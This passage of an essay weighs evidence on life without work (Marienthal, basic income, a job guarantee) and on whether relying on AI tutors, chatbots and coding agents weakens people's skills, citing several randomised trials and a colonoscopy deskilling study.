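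Andrew Clark, another economist, found in British data that unemployment hurt men less when more of the people around them were also out of work. Much of the harm may therefore be shame, which ought to fade if nobody worked. Marienthal casts doubt on this, because having unemployed neighbours was little comfort there. But its people had been out of work for only a few years and still thought of having a job as normal.

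Korinek and Juelfs argue that people can find structure, company and meaning outside work. In their economic model, people value these things as well as income and leisure. As machines produce more and human labour becomes less valuable, the best policy is to let people stop working, beginning with those who produce least and like their jobs least. Under this policy, people who enjoy their jobs enough keep working, even if they produce nothing.

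In Korinek and Juelfs's model, governments have two reasons to subsidise work. A person's work may benefit others in ways that the wage doesn't reflect, or he may underestimate how much it benefits him. The ideal subsidy equals the sum of these two overlooked benefits, converted into money. To illustrate the second, they describe someone who spends his days lonely but would be happier in a job with a regular schedule and some company. His situation is close to what Russell fears. Russell's worry about competence would fit into the model too, because workers who preserve essential knowledge benefit everyone else.

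In the long run, though, Korinek and Juelfs expect society to find better ways of providing what people now get from work, and they prefer a UBI to payments with a work requirement. They want governments to present the end of work as humanity's well-deserved retirement, and accept that it may take a new generation to embrace the idea. They call this a conjecture. The comparison with retirement fits poorly for a 20-year-old whom nobody has ever needed, because retired people can look back on decades of being useful.

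### A guaranteed job

In 2020 Austria's employment service began an experiment in Marienthal with a job guarantee, the policy that Susskind compares with UBI. The service guaranteed work to residents who had been unemployed for a long time. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, found that the guarantee improved people's economic and non-economic wellbeing, but not their physical health.

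The same two economists write in *Welfare for the 21st century* (Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, 2026) that nearly everyone accepted the offer. Participants reported large improvements in social contact, the structure of their days, their sense of collective purpose and the recognition they got from others. Their incomes rose by only €153 a month, so money is unlikely to explain all of these improvements. The net cost to the public was about €220 per participant per month.

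This is probably the best evidence that an income is not enough, because the participants already had benefits to live on and still gained a great deal from having work. Maximilian Kasy also helped run the German cash trial, and he and Lukas Lehner see the two policies as complementary. Cash gives people security and control over their lives, and a guaranteed job helps those who lack company, recognition and a reason to get up. But the participants lived in a country where most adults work, so part of the benefit may have been relief from the shame of being unemployed. They might also have felt differently about the jobs if they had known that a robot could do them better.

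### Does work give people meaning in the first place?

Susskind thinks the evidence is too mixed to assume that work is irreplaceable as a source of meaning. In a survey of 17 rich countries, only a quarter of adults mentioned their occupation when asked what made life meaningful. Almost 70 per cent of American workers are not engaged in their work, and almost 40 per cent of British people think their work makes no meaningful contribution to the world. He concludes that work can give people meaning but isn't necessary for it. If most adults stopped working, they might find meaning in whatever they did instead.

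He also points out that people have not always admired work. Ancient Thebes barred a man from office unless he had kept out of trade for ten years. This shows that a society can despise paid work, but it is a less helpful model of life without a role, because Greek citizens, who had slaves to work for them, still had to govern and fight.

Robert Skidelsky, Keynes's biographer, attacks the same premise in *Economic Possibilities for Ourselves*. He denies that work has always been the main source of meaning and calls the choice between "jobs" and "idleness" a false dichotomy. Surveys show that people in most developed countries would like to work less, and some might accept lower pay in return. He thinks education can help them use the time well. But people who want to work less may still want some work, and Skidelsky assumes there will be some left to share when he says that full employment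 "need not mean full-time employment". Russell could accept nearly all of this and still worry about a world without work.

A related reply, which Frayne (2019) attributes to the philosopher Michael Cholbi in *Reflections on 'The Future of Work, Technology and Basic Income'*, is that people depend on jobs because they have few other ways to earn respect. Cholbi suggests that we may have adapted to wanting employment and have no inherent need for it. Frayne also discusses the journalist Amber A'Lee Frost, who compares future recipients of UBI to bored American housewives of the 1950s, secure but cut off from public life. He answers that those women were unhappy because they were isolated, and that taking away their financial security would not have helped them. He is right to defend that security, but governments would still have the harder job of giving people a public life.

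### Being needed as a form of protection

Joanna Bryson, who teaches AI governance at the Hertie School in Berlin, dislikes basic income for reasons close to Russell's. In *Basic Income Is Posthumanist* (2025), she suspects that many technologists favour basic income because they think most people's endeavours aren't worth much. She is more worried about power than about fulfilment. She argues that when people pay us for a skill, they depend on us, which makes us safer. People with no part in the economy become "expendable, at least in the eyes of tyrants", and whoever pays their income can stop paying it.

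Bryson disputes the premise that a state payment can replace the security of being useful. Supporters of UBI often argue the reverse. According to Frayne, the philosopher Matt Zwolinski sees it as a protection against tyrants, because people with a guaranteed income can refuse the demands of a bad boss or an overbearing benefits official. Both arguments have some force, because a UBI makes people less dependent on their employers and more dependent on the government. How safe that is depends on how easily the government could cut the payment. A share in the machines might be harder to take away than a monthly grant.

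Bryson would rather raise minimum wages and improve working conditions, so that more people have money to hire each other. This could work as long as employers need people. In Russell's scenario it would make matters worse, because making human labour more expensive gives employers another reason to buy machines. Her objection to basic income would still apply, because people nobody needed would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines, even if they had found plenty of satisfying things to do.

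## Does relying on AI make people less able?

To find out whether AI makes people less able, researchers have to test them without it. People with a chatbot often do better work than people without one, but this is weak evidence of what either group has learned. It is more useful to compare the unaided work of people who have been using AI with that of people who never had it, or with the users' own work before they started.

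People can lose a skill or never learn it in the first place. Russell's argument rests mainly on people never learning skills, but one of the best-known studies is about experienced doctors.

### Nineteen endoscopists

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that began using AI to spot polyps in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The clinics used the software only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it before and after it was introduced. Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The researchers suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the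 software and concentrated less without it.

AI may not have caused the whole fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations nearly doubled, and the busier doctors may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the scope, the stage when they do most of their looking.

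On the days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, fewer than before they had the software, though the gap could be chance. This is also odd, because in randomised trials such software raises the detection rate by about eight percentage points on average. Either the doctors had got so much worse that the software made up only half of the loss, as Budzyń and colleagues think, or the clinics were now seeing patients with fewer adenomas.

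### Learning with the answers to hand

The evidence on learning is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. They solved 48 per cent more practice problems than students working alone, but scored 17 per cent worse on the later test, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. Others used a version that gave hints instead of answers. They solved 127 per cent more practice problems, but did only about as well on the test as the students without AI.

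Adults learning on the job show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that would write all the code if asked. The programmers with AI were not significantly faster. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, they averaged 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the others (InfoQ, 2026), a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. This is a problem for anyone who hopes people will move up from doing the work to supervising the machines, since supervisors need to be able to find faults.

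Shen and Tamkin expected the loss to be greater with agents, which edit the code directly and leave the user less to do. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *(Im)Paired Programming*, where 54 computer science students built a variant of noughts and crosses with either an agent or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent built a more accurate game in less time, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. Novices with the agent also handed in work as accurate as the experts', so an employer who saw only the finished games couldn't have told which students understood programming.

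The harm can start quickly, though it may be small. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve a series of fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which was removed without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57 per cent of those three and the control group 74 per cent. But the researchers had excluded people who did badly earlier on, and AI made weak participants harder to identify, so more of them may have stayed in the AI group. A second experiment, with 585 people after exclusions, fixed this problem, and the AI group solved 71 per cent to the control group's 77. People who had used AI were also more likely to skip a problem without trying in the first experiment. The second found a difference in the same direction, but it could have been due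 to chance.

### Asking for answers, asking for hints

How people used the AI seems to matter a lot. In the second fractions experiment, the 61 per cent of the AI group who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. Among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, the four who just had the AI write their code averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. The seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent, nearly as much as the people without AI.

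These comparisons are less reliable than the trials they come from, because participants chose for themselves whether to ask the AI for hints, ask it for answers or ignore it. In the fractions experiment, people who had the AI and ignored it solved 89 per cent of the final problems, well above the control group, which had no AI. Since ignoring the AI could not have taught them fractions, they were probably more determined or more capable to begin with, in some way that the easy pretest missed. The people who asked for answers may have been less so.

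Two larger trials from 2026 appear to contradict each other. In *Teaching with Gemini*, Google tested its own AI tutor with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. Teachers used the tutor in half of their weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks, and students who had it gained 0.26 standard deviations over those who didn't. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland would add an AI assistant to their courses. Compared with students in other sections of the same course, those with access got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower and took far less part in online coursework.

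The Maryland result is strange because few students used the assistant. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that, by the paper's own figures, only about 15 per cent of the students with access ever opened it. If those students accounted for the whole fall in grades, each of them would have had to drop by about two and a half standard deviations, enough to take an average student almost to the bottom of a class of 100. Either the assistant changed how instructors taught and how everyone else studied, or the instructors in the two groups differed by chance, which can easily happen with only 30 of them. The trial is also poor evidence about tutoring, because the assistant gave direct answers unless an instructor changed the setting, and only two instructors had it set to guide students at the end of the term.

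The two trials tested different things. In Sierra Leone, a teacher put the tutor into the lesson and 69 per cent of students used it, whereas the Maryland students got a link. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) quotes Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, as saying that AI in education is neither "all good" nor "all bad".

### Who wants a machine that stands back?

Russell thinks that a well-designed machine would sometimes decline to help, as a parent does when a child is learning to tie shoelaces. The Turkish trial suggests that holding back can prevent the harm, and a later trial suggests that it can improve learning. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, let instructors design AI tools for their own classes and chose at random which classes would get the tools a term later. Most of the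 instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. Across 7,200 students, the tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.32 standard deviations, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.59. Hamsa Bastani, who led the Turkish trial, also helped run this one. The researchers can't tell which features of the tools raised scores, so holding back may not explain the whole gain.

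It's hard to get an AI to hold back. One professor in the trial rewrote the instructions several times, and the AI still "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions". A better model would probably fix that, but Russell's more serious doubt is whether people would choose machines that hold back, or keep using them.

The experiments give Russell a good deal of support. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students preferred the agent even though they said they understood less of their code. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once help was unavailable. When Shen and Tamkin piloted their experiment on an online platform, about a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after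 a stern warning.

Students in Li and colleagues' trial seem not to have minded the restraint. Of those who answered a survey, 16 times as many said the AI had improved the course as said it had made it worse. But it was their instructors who had chosen the restraint, because instructors want students to learn, and the students had an exam to pass.

Having to perform without AI may change how people use it. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found that an AI tutor improved learning among university students preparing for an exam with a reward attached. In the fractions experiments, by contrast, people were paid the same however many answers they got right. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers 10,419 competitive programmers over eight years. Those whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved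 more slowly, but only if they had no link to the big international contests, where entrants have to work without AI. This may be because the contests select people who practise properly. Still, these results fit Russell's premise that people learn largely because they have to, and they make his scenario look worse, because nobody in it would need to test what people can do without AI.

### Calculators and satellite navigation

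People have worried about this before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who warned that writing would make people forgetful. The king may have been right about memory, as few people now can recite an epic poem, but hardly anyone would give up writing to get that skill back. Calculators have left many adults slow at long division, and drivers who follow satellite navigation often couldn't retrace the route without it. Neither tool has caused an obvious general decline in ability. Countries where calculators are common still train plenty of engineers, who use the time they save to work on harder problems.

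This record is a good reason to doubt that losing one skill leads to losing the rest, but it is less reassuring about a machine that could take over all of them. Each of the earlier tools took over one step and left people to understand the others. An engineer with a calculator, for example, still has to know which numbers to divide and notice when the answer is absurd.

Russell contrasts books, which only store knowledge, with capable machines, which could also act on it. Calculators fall in between because they act on what they store, but only within arithmetic. Coding agents can do more. The novices in Balepur and colleagues' study could use them to produce a working game without knowing much about how it worked, which no programming manual would have let them do.

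Socrates also complained that if you question a piece of writing, it only repeats itself. AI can answer questions, which makes it a far better teacher than a book but also a better substitute for learning. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, an American test for entry to graduate school, gained about as much from AI tutors as from human ones. AI therefore makes knowledge both easier to acquire and less necessary, and earlier tools give little guide to which effect would be stronger.

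Aviation may be the most useful precedent. Pilots have sometimes relied too heavily on automation at the expense of safety (Fortune, 2025). Airlines kept the autopilot, but they regularly send pilots to simulators to practise for when it fails. They pay for this training because somebody still has to land the plane. A society that trusted its machines completely might see no reason to pay for people to maintain their skills.

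### From one skill to a civilisation

Russell's warning is about generations, but these studies covered much shorter periods. The fractions experiments lasted about fifteen minutes and the programming trial about an hour. The Polish study compared two three-month periods, and the university trials mostly measured single terms. A person who does slightly worse at fractions after ten minutes with a chatbot might recover with an evening's practice, so we shouldn't assume the loss would build up over a lifetime. Similarly, one programmer's failure to master Trio wouldn't leave society without programmers.

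The experiments could also understate the danger. Everyone in them grew up learning with little help from AI, was taught by teachers who had none, and could still expect to need some skills of their own. Russell expects the demand for people's work to disappear, but it remained in both these experiments and the cash trials.

Better data may not arrive by itself. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies can track how millions of people use AI, but can't tell from those records whether anyone is learning. Controlled experiments can show this, but only for small groups. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale.

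Longer experiments will also need people who don't use AI, who are getting hard to find. Balepur and colleagues gave their comparison group a limited chatbot partly because they doubted that students would comply if told not to use AI. A trial that followed children from their first day at school to their first job would have to keep some of them away from AI for well over a decade, and few parents would agree.
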